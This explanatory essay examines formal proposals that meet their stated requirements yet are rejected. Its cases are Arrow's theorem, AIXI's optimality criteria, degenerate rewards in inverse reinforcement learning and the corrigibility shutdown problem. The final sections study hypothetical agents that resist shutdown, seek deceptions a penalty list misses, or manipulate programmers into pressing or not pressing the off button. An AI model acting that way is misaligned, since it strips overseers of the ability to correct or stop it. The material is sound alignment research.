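# When a formal solution meets every stated requirement and researchers reject it anyway

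## How a proposal can meet every stated requirement and still be rejected

Researchers in decision theory and AI alignment often start on a problem by listing the properties a good solution must have, before they judge any solutions. Each property is called a *desideratum*, or requirement. Someone then offers a *formal proposal*, which is a solution precise enough (an equation, an algorithm, a voting rule) that a proof can settle whether it has those properties. Fairly often, the researchers who wrote the list reject a proposal even though a correct proof shows that it meets every requirement. Voting theory has an old example that takes very little mathematics to follow.

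### Arrow's conditions and the voter who decides everything

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked which procedures could turn the preferences of individual people into a single ranking for society. Earlier writers had mostly taken particular voting methods and studied their properties. Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, started from the other end: he wrote down conditions and asked what could satisfy them. The conditions have since settled into a standard form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out. Each voter ranks the options from best to worst, possibly with ties, and one ranking from every voter makes up a *profile*. Leaving one condition aside for the moment, these are the demands on a voting rule:

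- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible profile. Three options have 13 possible rankings, counting ties, so three voters can produce 13³ = 2,197 profiles.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, never a cycle.
- Unanimity: if every voter puts x above y, so does the social ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the social ranking of x against y depends only on how each voter ranks x against y.

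Three voters each rank three options, A, B and C, and ABC means the ranking with A first and C last. The example compares three rules on two profiles, each made up of one ranking per voter. The points rule gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place.

| Rule | Voters rank ABC, BCA, CAB | Voters rank BAC, CAB, BCA |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | BCA |
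| Points | three-way tie, 3 points each | BCA, with 4, 3 and 2 points |
| Copy voter 1 | ABC | BAC |

Majority voting produces a cycle on the first profile, so it fails social ordering. The points rule avoids the cycle but violates independence. No voter changes how they rank A relative to C between the two profiles, yet A and C tie in the first and C beats A in the second, only because B's position in the rankings changed.

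A rule that simply copies voter 1's ranking meets every condition. Voter 1 has a ranking in all 2,197 profiles, so the rule always produces a ranking. If all three voters put x above y, then voter 1 does too, so the rule satisfies unanimity. It also satisfies independence, because the result for x and y depends only on how voter 1 ranks x and y. The conditions therefore exclude two sensible methods but allow a rule that ignores two of the three voters.

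A rule like this is a *degenerate solution*, one that meets the criteria without doing any of the intended work, which here was to combine several people's preferences. Anyone who objects to it relies on a further requirement, that no one person should decide everything. Until somebody writes that down, it is a *tacit requirement*, a property that people demand but have not listed.

Nondictatorship was on Arrow's list from the outset, as the fifth condition in the 1950 paper. He called a rule dictatorial if there is one person whose strict preference between any two options always determines their social ranking, whatever everyone else prefers. Other people may still decide the ranking where the dictator is indifferent. A rule that returns the same ranking however people vote is always defined, satisfies independence trivially and has no dictator. Arrow excluded it by requiring that no choice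 between two options be fixed in advance. He derived unanimity, which was not on his original list, from that requirement, independence, and a condition that an option cannot lose by rising in people's rankings. He described the conditions as "value judgments" that "could be called into question".

Arrow's theorem shows that with three or more options and a finite number of voters, no rule meets the four conditions above and also avoids a dictator. So the four conditions, without the ban on dictators, allow only dictatorships.

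A coalition of voters is *decisive* if the social ranking puts x above y whenever all its members do, for any x and y and however everyone else votes. By unanimity, the whole electorate is decisive. Suppose a decisive coalition is split into two parts. The first part ranks the options ABC, the second ranks them BCA, and everyone outside the coalition ranks them CAB. The whole coalition puts B above C, so the social ranking must too. If the social ranking puts A level with B or higher, then A is above C, which only the first part wanted. If it puts A below B, then B is above A, which only the second part wanted. Either way, one part gets its way against all the other voters on some pair of options, and by independence it will do so whenever voters divide the same way on that pair.

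That power then spreads to other pairs. The blogger eigentaylor, in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, compares a closely related step to a contagion. Suppose a coalition can always get p ranked above q when everyone else opposes it. Let its members rank r, p, q in that order, and let all other voters put both q and r above p, in either order. The social ranking has r above p by unanimity and p above q by the coalition's power, so it has r above q however the others rank r and q. When a decisive coalition is split in two, one part is therefore always decisive itself, so repeatedly splitting a finite electorate eventually leaves a single decisive person.

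### Infinitely many voters

With infinitely many voters the splitting need not end, and in 1970 the mathematician Peter Fishburn proved that a rule can then satisfy all of Arrow's conditions, including the ban on dictators. (A footnote in *Arrow’s Theorem, Ultrafilters, and Reverse Mathematics* credits Julian Blau with apparently knowing this in 1960; he never published his proof.)

The construction classifies every set S of voters as large, with μ(S) = 1, or small, with μ(S) = 0. The whole electorate is large, each single voter is small, and the value of the union of two sets with no members in common is the sum of their values. The social ranking puts x above y exactly when the set of voters who put x above y is large. If neither the set of voters who prefer x nor the set who prefer y is large, x and y tie.

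In a few short steps, eigentaylor checks each requirement in turn. If everyone puts x above y, the voters who do so are the whole electorate, which is a large set, so x wins. Independence holds because only the voters' views on x and y enter the calculation. If one voter puts x above y and all the others put y above x, the others have measure 1 − 0 = 1 and win, so nobody is a dictator. It remains to rule out a cycle. Suppose x is at least level with y, and y is at least level with z. Then the voters who put y above x form a small set, and so do the voters who put z above y. Anyone who puts z above x must also put y above x or z above y, so μ(z above x) ≤ 0 + 0 = 0, and x is at least level with z.

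All of this is correct. But when the electorate is divided into the three camps from before, ABC, BCA and CAB, the rule ignores two of them. The measures of the camps add up to 1 and each is either 0 or 1, so exactly one camp is large, and the social ranking is that camp's ranking. If we number the voters and split the winning camp into odd and even, exactly one of the halves would have been enough to decide the result. We can keep splitting the deciding half in this way forever without reaching a single voter. Any finite set of voters, even the first billion, is small, and the rest can overrule it.

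Kirman and Sondermann (1972), in *Arrow's theorem, many agents, and invisible dictators*, argued that a kind of dictator remains at the end of this endless narrowing. Their result is most striking when the electorate is modelled as a continuous mass in which no individual has any weight. In that case, as Torres (2002) explains in *Smallness of Invisible Dictators*, the invisible dictator is the limit of arbitrarily small decisive coalitions. For any fraction of the population, such as a millionth, some coalition smaller than that can decide every question.

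Menon (2016), in *Differentiating Infinite Voting Populations using Ultrafilters*, states their complaint as a formal condition. Mathematicians call the collection of large sets an *ultrafilter*, and the ultrafilters on the set of voters V form a bigger space, βV. Each real voter corresponds to one point of βV, the ultrafilter of all sets containing that voter. The remaining points are idealised voters whose preferences are limits of real voters' preferences. The new condition extends Arrow's ban on dictators from V to βV, so no voter, real or idealised, may have strict preferences that the social ranking always follows. Fishburn's rule fails this condition because its ultrafilter is such a voter. Every other rule that meets Arrow's remaining conditions fails it too, so under the new condition Arrow's impossibility result also holds for infinite electorates.

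Bossert and Suzumura (2009), in *Decisive coalitions and coherence properties*, dispute the complaint. They grant that these rules keep "a dictatorial flavor" in the bigger space, but reply that this does not make the rules themselves dictatorial. They are right on the letter of Arrow's condition, since an idealised voter is not a real person and holds no power. Whether that is good enough depends on what the ban on dictators was for. The rules satisfy someone who wanted to keep out tyrants, but not someone who wanted power spread widely across the population.

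### Four diagnoses of a rejection

Everyone in this dispute accepts the theorems, but they disagree about what, if anything, has gone wrong. There are four possible answers, and each calls for a different fix.

The list may have a *missing requirement*, meaning that it leaves out something that matters. The sign of this is that people reject a proposal even though it satisfies the list in its ordinary wording as well as in symbols. For example, without the ban on dictators, Arrow's conditions allow a rule that copies voter 1's ranking. This rule respects unanimous wishes and disregards irrelevant options under any reading of those phrases, so the fix is to add the ban.

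A requirement is *mistranslated* when the list states it correctly in words but the formula is weaker than those words or means something different. Suppose people meant by nondictatorship that no tiny part of society should decide everything. Arrow's formula rules out only a single voter who decides everything. That is enough in a finite electorate, because the splitting argument always ends at an individual, but an infinite electorate can satisfy the formula while a tiny group still decides everything. To show that a requirement was mistranslated, a critic has to produce a concrete case in which the formula holds and the verbal requirement fails, or the reverse. The repair is to rewrite the formula, as in the move from V to βV.

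An *unrealistic assumption* leaves the proof valid but assumes away the hard part of the problem. Fishburn's rule needs an infinite electorate. It also needs a way of sorting sets of voters into large and small, which Bossert and Suzumura note can be proved to exist only by non-constructive methods such as the axiom of choice. Mihara later gave a concrete example of such a rule in *Arrow's Theorem, countably many agents, and more visible invisible dictators*, but computing its results requires an "oracle", a hypothetical device that answers questions no ordinary program can. Researchers can test for an unrealistic assumption by replacing the suspect premise with a realistic one and checking whether the result survives. For a national election it does not, because the electorate is finite, and with finitely many voters any rule that meets Arrow's other conditions has a dictator. An infinite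 electorate is easier to defend when the "voters" are an unending line of future generations, and economists have applied the idea to problems with an infinite time horizon.

Finally, the critics may be wrong. In a *mistaken objection* the solution is sound and they should withdraw the rejection. The evidence for this is that the objection, once somebody spells it out, rests on a false belief about what the proposal does, or condemns other solutions that the critics are happy with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a nice example in Zelig, a man with no preferences of his own who takes on those of whoever is sitting closest. Put him on a committee of three that decides by majority vote. Two of the three rankings are now always identical, so Zelig is always on the winning side, and by Arrow's definition he is the committee's dictator. In fact he is following someone else, and the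 vote is as democratic as it ever was. A critic who threw out majority voting here because it "has a dictator" would be misled by the technical term. (Under unrestricted domain the case cannot come up, because the rule must also handle profiles in which Zelig disagrees with both colleagues.)

The complaint about invisible dictators is harder to classify. In Bossert and Suzumura's view, it is close to a mistaken objection. For anyone who cares about concentrated power, it shows that a requirement was mistranslated into formal terms. Someone who only wants to run elections can ignore both readings and object to the unrealistic assumption instead.

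### Agents in place of voting rules

In AI alignment and decision theory, the formal proposal is more often a design for an agent, a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them. A *policy* is a rule that specifies what an agent does in every situation it could face. Like a voting rule, a policy covers all possible inputs in advance, so a requirement can concern its behaviour in cases that never occur.

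A *utility function* U assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Arrow did without such numbers, on the assumption that utility "is not measurable in any sense relevant to welfare economics", and worked with rankings alone. Rankings are not enough once an agent has to weigh risks. An *expected utility maximiser* picks the action with the highest probability-weighted score under its utility function:

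EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summing over all outcomes o,

where P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a. An action that leads to an outcome worth 10 with probability one half, and otherwise to an outcome worth 0, scores 5. The maximiser prefers it to a certain outcome worth 4, and would switch to the certain outcome if that were worth 6, although the order of the three outcomes is the same in both cases. The sizes of the numbers thus give a designer something to adjust when the list demands a particular behaviour, such as leaving a shutdown button for people to press.

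## Criteria that almost any solution satisfies

Arrow's conditions exclude majority voting and the points rule even without the ban on dictators. Other criteria exclude nothing, or so little that terrible solutions pass along with good ones. A correct proof that a proposal meets such a criterion may give no reason to prefer that proposal. Researchers have run into this problem with AIXI, the standard theoretical model of an ideal learning agent, and with methods that infer what people want from their actions.

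### AIXI and Pareto optimality

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that starts without any knowledge of its surroundings and learns to collect reward. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An *environment* ν gives the probability of each observation and reward, depending on everything that has happened so far. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program can simulate and gives each one a weight w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. An environment with a 10-bit program gets 1,024 times the weight of one that needs 20 bits. The *value* V(π, ν) is the total reward that policy π can expect in ν, with later rewards counting for less and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. AIXI follows the policy π that maximises

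Σ w(ν) × V(π, ν), summing over all computable environments ν.

No computer can carry out this calculation, so AIXI serves as a theoretical standard. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still presents it as the upper bound on a measure of machine intelligence.

An agent built for one particular environment will usually beat AIXI there, so Hutter needed another sense in which AIXI is optimal. Hutter (2002), in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, borrowed one from economics. A policy is *Pareto optimal* in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. His proof that AIXI qualifies takes a few lines. If some policy did at least as well as AIXI everywhere and better somewhere, its weighted sum would be higher than AIXI's, because every weight is positive. But AIXI by definition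 has the highest weighted sum.

Thirteen years later, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that every other policy is Pareto optimal too. Suppose an agent's first button press, left or right, permanently determines its reward. If the class contains a single environment, where right always gives a reward of 1 and left gives 0, only policies that start with right are Pareto optimal. If the class also contains an environment with the rewards reversed, every policy is Pareto optimal. The class of all computable environments contains a reversal of this kind for every choice an agent could face.

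The general proof works the same way. Suppose a policy π, however bad, has a rival that does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then differ after some history h, where π takes an action a and the rival takes another. We can build an environment that replays the observations and rewards of h, then gives reward 1 forever if the next action is a and 0 forever otherwise. Both policies receive the same rewards until the end of h, but after that only π receives any. The rival therefore does worse in this environment, which contradicts the assumption. Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments". They always belong to the class, because a program for one needs to store only a finite history and a single action, even if no program can compute π itself.

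An agent that presses the same key forever is therefore Pareto optimal, and so is one that acts at random until it breaks. The formula matches Hutter's sentence exactly, but there was no requirement that the criterion separate good agents from bad ones. Hutter called Pareto optimality only a necessary condition, but it rules out no agents because every agent meets it. A simple way to catch this problem is to check whether a policy that nobody would defend passes. Engineers who verify software run similar "vacuity checks" on their specifications.

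### Dogmatic priors

Hutter's 2002 paper also contained a stricter version of the criterion, which does exclude some policies. A policy is *balanced Pareto optimal* if no other policy has a higher weighted sum Σ w(ν) × V(π, ν), so that another policy's gains in some environments never outweigh its losses in others. But AIXI meets this criterion because it maximises the same sum, with the same weights. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed this sum in 2007 as a measure of machine intelligence. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, contains a short proof that a policy is balanced Pareto optimal exactly when it has the maximum score on that measure.

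Those weights depend on the seemingly harmless choice of programming language (technically, of universal Turing machine), because the language determines the length of the shortest program for each environment. For a system that only makes predictions, changing the language changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI has no such protection, because its beliefs also determine what it observes.

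Their main example is the *dogmatic prior*. The dogma can be any computable policy π. Let ε be a small number, say 0.01, and let ξ be the ordinary weighted mixture of all environments. Let "hell" be an environment that behaves just like ξ as long as the agent follows π, and gives reward 0 forever once it deviates. Some programming language gives hell a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, so the agent starts out about 99% sure that it is in hell. While the agent follows π, hell and ξ make identical predictions, so no observation can change its confidence. If it deviates, it expects a reward of at most 0.01/1.01, about 0.0099. If it follows π, it expects whatever reward π would normally get. As long as that is more than 0.01, AIXI keeps following π.

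Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, and π is a policy that gets every third bit right. AIXI with this prior then earns 1/3 per bit, while tossing a coin would earn 1/2. It also follows that AIXI can score close to the minimum on the intelligence measure if the measure uses a different language, and that in some language "do nothing" scores close to the maximum. For an agent with a fixed lifespan, Leike and Hutter constructed a language in which all policies share the highest score, so the stricter criterion doesn't exclude any policy either.

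Leike and Hutter concede that these languages are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory account of which languages are natural. Requiring a short translation to and from some reference language only moves the problem to the choice of reference. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) treats the question as still open and offers a partial answer: a class of machines with desirable properties for induction cannot allow arbitrary weights. The Pareto result is more damaging than the dogmatic prior because it holds in every language. The dogmatic prior shows only that AIXI can go badly wrong, and a sensible choice of weights might prevent that.

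### Criteria that AIXI fails

Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, had already written that the hard part was finding a notion of optimality "sufficiently strong but still satisfiable". The main replacement is *asymptotic optimality*, which Lattimore and Hutter (2011) defined in two versions in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, the gap between the best achievable value and its own value shrinks to zero over time. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap shrinks to zero.

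AIXI itself fails this criterion. Laurent Orseau proved that it eventually stops exploring because it expects further exploration to lose more reward than it gains. If a better option opens up afterwards, AIXI never discovers it. Exploring more can fix this. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) describes the earlier notions as "trivial or subjective" and studies an agent that draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a long stretch, and then draws again. Its expected gap shrinks to zero. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) introduced Inq, an agent that explores more when it expects to learn more, and proved that it meets the strong version of the criterion if its planning horizon is bounded.

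Unfortunately, the criterion measures the gap between the agent's value and the best value achievable from its current situation. Once an agent has fallen into a trap with no way out, the two values are equally low and the gap is zero. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) write in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that "an agent in a trap is (finally) acting optimally". Ruining itself early is therefore another degenerate way for an agent to satisfy the criterion.

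Cohen and colleagues also proved that even the intended solutions are dangerous. If near-maximal reward forever is not available, as they assume, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must keep trying every computable course of action, because any of them might start to yield more reward. With probability 1, every event therefore either happens at some point or becomes permanently out of the agent's reach. This includes the agent's own destruction, so the agent either gets destroyed or loses the ability to bring about its own destruction, which would seriously handicap a capable machine in the real world. Their own proposal, an agent called Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor and has the modest guarantee that its performance will eventually at least match the mentor's.

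Researchers still use the asymptotic criterion. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) prove that AIQI, an agent that predicts its own future rewards without a model of the environment, meets a slightly relaxed form of the strong version. The proof assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the truth about those rewards, which depend on how the agent behaves. AIQI also takes random actions at a fixed rate forever, so it will eventually try any given short sequence of actions, including disastrous ones.

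### Rewards that fit any behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) looked for a reward function under which the observed policy is optimal. A reward of zero everywhere always meets this requirement, because it makes all actions equally good.

The algebra makes this plain. Let P_π be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the observed policy, and P_a the same matrix for an agent that always takes action a. With discount factor γ and a vector R of rewards for the states, the observed policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

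(P_a − P_π)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≤ 0.

The factor (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists how good each state is under the observed policy, so the condition is that no alternative action leads to better states on average. R = 0 satisfies this condition for any policy (Brown University lecture slides, 2024).

The formula is a mistranslation of the requirement. When someone asks for a reward that explains a person's behaviour, they mean that the person would have behaved differently if the reward had been different. But a reward satisfies the formula as long as the behaviour is not a mistake under that reward.

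Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and suggested fixing it by picking the reward that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from its rivals. Consider a person at a drinks machine who always presses the tea button and never the coffee button. There is one state, and rewards attach to the two actions. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the widest margin comes from giving tea 1 and coffee −1. That excludes the zero reward, but the rule, not the evidence, sets the strength of the preference. Someone who barely notices the difference between the drinks gets the same inferred reward as someone who cannot stand coffee. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts a related criticism, that margin methods treat the demonstration as a clear winner that must beat every alternative by a fixed amount.

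Most researchers have since moved to *noisy rationality*, the assumption that people choose each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. If our drinker presses tea four times out of five, the rewards of tea and coffee must differ by ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. The zero reward predicts an even split, so it no longer fits. The assumption can rule it out because it specifies how wants turn into actions. But people also make systematic mistakes, and under this assumption someone who presses tea out of habit looks the same as someone who loves it.

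### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without that assumption. They model a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy and so contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy if p(R) equals that policy. They even assume that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every state.

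Suppose the drinker who always presses tea in fact slightly prefers coffee, but presses the tea button out of habit and would break the habit only if coffee were better by more than 0.5. The table compares this true account with the three degenerate pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann construct, and with a version of the true account in which both signs are flipped. The last column shows what a helper would bring her based on the reward in each row.

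| Account | What the planner presses | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Helper brings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit (the truth) | Tea, unless coffee's reward is more than 0.5 higher | 0.2 | 0.5 | Coffee |
| Indifferent planner | Tea, whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Greedy planner | The button with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Anti-greedy planner | The button with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Coffee |
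| Habit, signs flipped | Tea, unless tea's reward is more than 0.5 higher | −0.2 | −0.5 | Tea |

All five accounts predict tea every time. More observation cannot help us choose between them, because the observer already knows everything she will ever do. Any reward function fits, since we can pair it with a planner that ignores the reward and presses tea.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that such a tie cannot be broken in the usual way, by preferring the simplest hypothesis. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program, as AIXI's weights do. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, so any compatible pair contains at least as much information as the policy, up to a small constant. A few extra lines of code turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs, so these are about as simple as any compatible pair can be. In the greedy pair, for example,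 the reward is 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else. Flipping the signs of both the planner and the reward also adds almost nothing to the program's length, so simplicity cannot be used to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, in which these small operations are short, because some other language could encode the true account as the single symbol "0". Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that the account we would call reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it must specify how strong each bias is and in which situations. They argue for this conjecture but do not prove it. The drinks machine fits it, since the habit account has to specify three numbers and "press tea, nothing matters" specifies none. Even if the conjecture is false, neither a preference for simplicity nor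 a penalty on long running times rules out the degenerate pairs. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex excludes the three standard pairs but not mixtures of them.

They propose adding *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want and when someone is being foolish. But observation alone can never supply or correct them. In one of their examples, Alice holds a full house at poker and calls instead of folding. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confident play that he has the better hand. The call fits both rewards, even though they are exact opposites. Finding that Alice was calculating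 from the cards could show which reward she had, but we would first need to know which of her internal states represented the cards.

### How much behaviour can reveal

Most work on the *identifiability* of rewards assumes a noisily rational planner and examines which reward functions remain possible given perfect data. For the drinks machine, perfect data determine the difference of 1.39 but not the overall level. With more states, the reward can vary in more ways. For any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, adding γ × (the expected Φ of the next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward leaves behaviour unchanged. Along any path, these additions cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting state, so every policy's total changes by the same amount.

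*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents the theorem that this *potential shaping* is the only ambiguity left, and gives two conventions for picking a single reward from the set. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to very general spaces of states and actions, where the reward can also take any value on events the observed person never reaches.

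Observing behaviour in different situations can narrow the set of possible rewards further. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in 2021 that behaviour under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to a constant. But an observer can rarely get the same person to discount the future at two different rates.

Recent work often does not require recovering the exact reward. Shaping is harmless while the environment stays the same, but if the probabilities of moving between states change, the added terms no longer cancel, and a reward learned in one environment can mislead in another. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that data from suitably varied environments guarantee a reward that transfers, even if they do not determine it completely. For games between several agents, *Learning Rewards in Strategic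 Games* (2026) requires only a reward that leads the players to approximately the same best responses as the true one. Observing a single fixed pair of policies can be too little to find even such a reward.

These goals are better criteria than the one from 2000, because they specify in advance which differences between rewards matter, and the zero reward generally fails them. The differences that matter depend on how the reward will be used. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the wrong reward can be good enough for a system that only imitates a person, but not for one meant to learn the person's real preferences. When the aim is to learn preferences, they expect some ambiguity, and some error in the assumed planner, to remain in all but very narrow domains. The identifiability theorems address only the ambiguity.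 They rule out the anti-greedy account of the tea drinker by assuming that she is roughly rational.

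## Utility indifference and the first proofs for a shutdown button

Designers who are not sure they have given a machine the right goal will want to be able to switch it off. But an expected utility maximiser has a reason to stop them, because it usually expects a lower score on its current utility function if it is switched off. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford looked for a utility function that removes this reason. They called an agent *corrigible* if it goes along with its makers' attempts to correct it. They studied the shutdown button because it was simple enough to analyse mathematically, and did not expect anyone to fit such a button to a real machine.

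### The five requirements

Their model has three steps. The agent takes a first action a. The programmers then either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent sees which. Finally it takes a second action, which may be to shut down. The programmers have a utility function U_N for normal operation, which may contain mistakes, and another, U_S, which rewards shutting down. The *shutdown problem* is to combine these into a single function U that meets five requirements:

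1. If someone presses the button, U gives the agent an incentive to shut down.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to do so.
4. U gives it an incentive to build other agents, including its own successors, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

Soares and colleagues wrote that a solution must meet "at least" these requirements, so they did not claim that meeting them would be enough. Later work has kept the list with amendments. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), for example, drops the third requirement because an agent about to cause a catastrophe should perhaps encourage people to stop it.

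### Why not fine the agent for resisting?

Before doing any calculations, Soares and colleagues reject the obvious idea of subtracting a large penalty from the agent's score whenever it deceives the programmers or blocks the button. Suppose the agent gains 100 points by staying switched on and loses 1,000 for any act on a list of deceptive acts. If it can mislead the programmers in a way the list does not cover, it still gains the full 100, so the penalty gives it a reason to look for such a way.

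They add that this would be a bad design even if the search always failed, because nobody should run code that looks for ways to harm them. They compare it to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread, to counteract the heating coil. They want an agent that never has the incentive.

This requirement is tacit: Soares and colleagues argue for it at length in their introduction but don't include it in their five numbered items. A penalty could satisfy every item about the button without satisfying this requirement. If the penalty happens to cover every harmful action available, the agent behaves perfectly. In the three-step model, this agent is indistinguishable from one that never wanted to resist, because the model includes only which action an agent picks. A stricter test would add new actions to the model and check whether the agent still behaves. A penalty fails that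 test if one of the new actions is a deception that its definition doesn't cover.

### Making the agent indifferent

The simplest way to combine the two functions is to use U_N if nobody presses the button, and otherwise to give the agent a fixed score c for shutting down. In the example below, the agent can carry on with its work, take a small penalty to talk the programmers out of pressing the button, or take the same penalty to provoke them into pressing it. Bold marks the action the agent would choose.

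| First action | U_N if nobody presses | Chance of a press | Score if c = 0 | Score if c = 10 | Score if c = 20 | Score under indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 10 | 50% | 5 | **10** | 15 | **10** |
| Talk them out of it | 9 | 10% | **8.1** | 9.1 | 10.1 | 9 |
| Provoke them | 9 | 90% | 0.9 | 9.9 | **18.9** | 9 |

If c is below 7.75, the agent would rather talk the programmers out of pressing the button than carry on. If c is above 10.25, it would rather provoke them into pressing it. Soares and colleagues prove in their first two theorems that both thresholds exist for any pair of actions of this kind, and that the less utility the agent loses by manipulating the programmers, the closer the thresholds move to 10. Setting c to 10, the most the agent can get without a press, removes both incentives. But the programmers would have to know that number in advance, and it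 can change. If the agent wins a lottery and can now achieve a U_N of 1,000, a shutdown score of 10 is far too low.

*Utility indifference*, which Armstrong proposed in 2010, leaves this calculation to the agent. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) recalls an alternative suggestion to make the machine believe that nobody would ever push the button. He objected that this belief is hard to define in basic terms, and that nobody can predict what a very intelligent machine will do with a false belief. He therefore changed the machine's values instead of its beliefs.

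Soares and colleagues adapted his method to their model. Let N(a) be the U_N that the agent expects after action a if nobody presses the button, and let S(a) be the U_S that it expects after a if somebody does. The combined function is

U = U_N if nobody presses,
U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does, where f(a) = N(a) − S(a).

The correction f offsets everything the agent would gain or lose through the press. Because f depends only on the first action, it is a constant by the time the agent chooses its second action and cannot affect that choice. The definition is therefore not circular, even though S(a) depends on what the agent does after a press, which in turn depends on U. After a press, the agent acts exactly as a U_S maximiser would and shuts down. This result is Theorem 3, and it satisfies the first requirement.

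Theorem 4 is about the first action. If nobody presses, the agent expects N(a). If somebody does, it expects S(a) + N(a) − S(a), which is also N(a). The probability of a press therefore doesn't affect the agent's expected utility, so the agent picks whichever action has the highest N(a) and never accepts a lower N(a) to make a press more or less likely. In the last column of the table, carrying on scores 10 and both manipulations score 9, so the agent carries on. The proof works for any finite set of actions, so in this respect indifference does better than a penalty. Adding a cleverer deception to the model does not help the agent if the deception lowers N(a) at all.

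It follows (Theorem 5) that the agent chooses its first action exactly as a U_N maximiser would if it were certain that nobody would press the button. The agent therefore behaves as though it had a false belief, which Armstrong had refused to give the machine. If nobody presses the button, it goes on maximising U_N. Soares and colleagues count this behaviour as meeting the fifth requirement, at least on one reading of "otherwise".

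### A button that improves the agent's luck

Soares and colleagues use a coin toss to show that Theorem 4 does not also settle the second and third requirements, although it appears to. Under U_N, heads is worth 10 to the agent and tails is worth 0. The agent can watch the toss, or first build a small arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin comes up tails.

If it watches, N = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so N = 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10, and the agent builds the arm. The coin still lands tails half the time, but the agent is then shut down and f gives it the 10 points of a win. The agent would build the arm even if construction took 4 points off every outcome, because N would be 6, which is still more than 5.

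The same reasoning works for a bet with any odds, so the agent will take wild gambles if it can arrange to be shut down whenever it loses. If it has no access to the button, it could commit itself to doing something destructive after every disappointment, so that the programmers press the button. The agent also has the opposite incentive if somebody else has built an arm that presses the button on heads, because removing the arm raises N from 0 to 5.

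So the design satisfies the first formal version of requirements 2 and 3 but violates both as people meant them. Under the formal version, an action was manipulative if it changed the chance of a press and had a lower N than some other action. No agent of this design prefers such an action. But the arm has a higher N, so it does not count as manipulative, although an agent that builds a machine to press its own button is plainly causing a press. The coin is a concrete case showing that the requirement was mistranslated. Soares and colleagues had already warned that their description was neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation, and they never claimed that the design solved the problem.

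They suggest that the agent might do better to ask what would happen if somebody intervened to keep the button unpressed, rather than what is likely given that it stays unpressed. Such an intervention would not change how the coin lands. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an explanatory article on the problem, describes several other attempted repairs. One gives the no-press case a weight of 0.75 and the press case 0.25, whatever their real probabilities. The article calls this an "ad-hoc hack", because expected utility normally uses the agent's actual probabilities and the rule makes an exception for one event.

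The article backs up this complaint about style with an example that gives even readers who don't mind hacks a reason to reject this one. In the example, an asteroid is 99% likely to hit the Earth, and the agent commits to pressing the button if and only if it hits. Every impact then falls in the case where the button is pressed, which always has a weight of 0.25, so the agent plans as if it had cut the chance of an impact from 99% to 25%.

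### Machinery that will not stop

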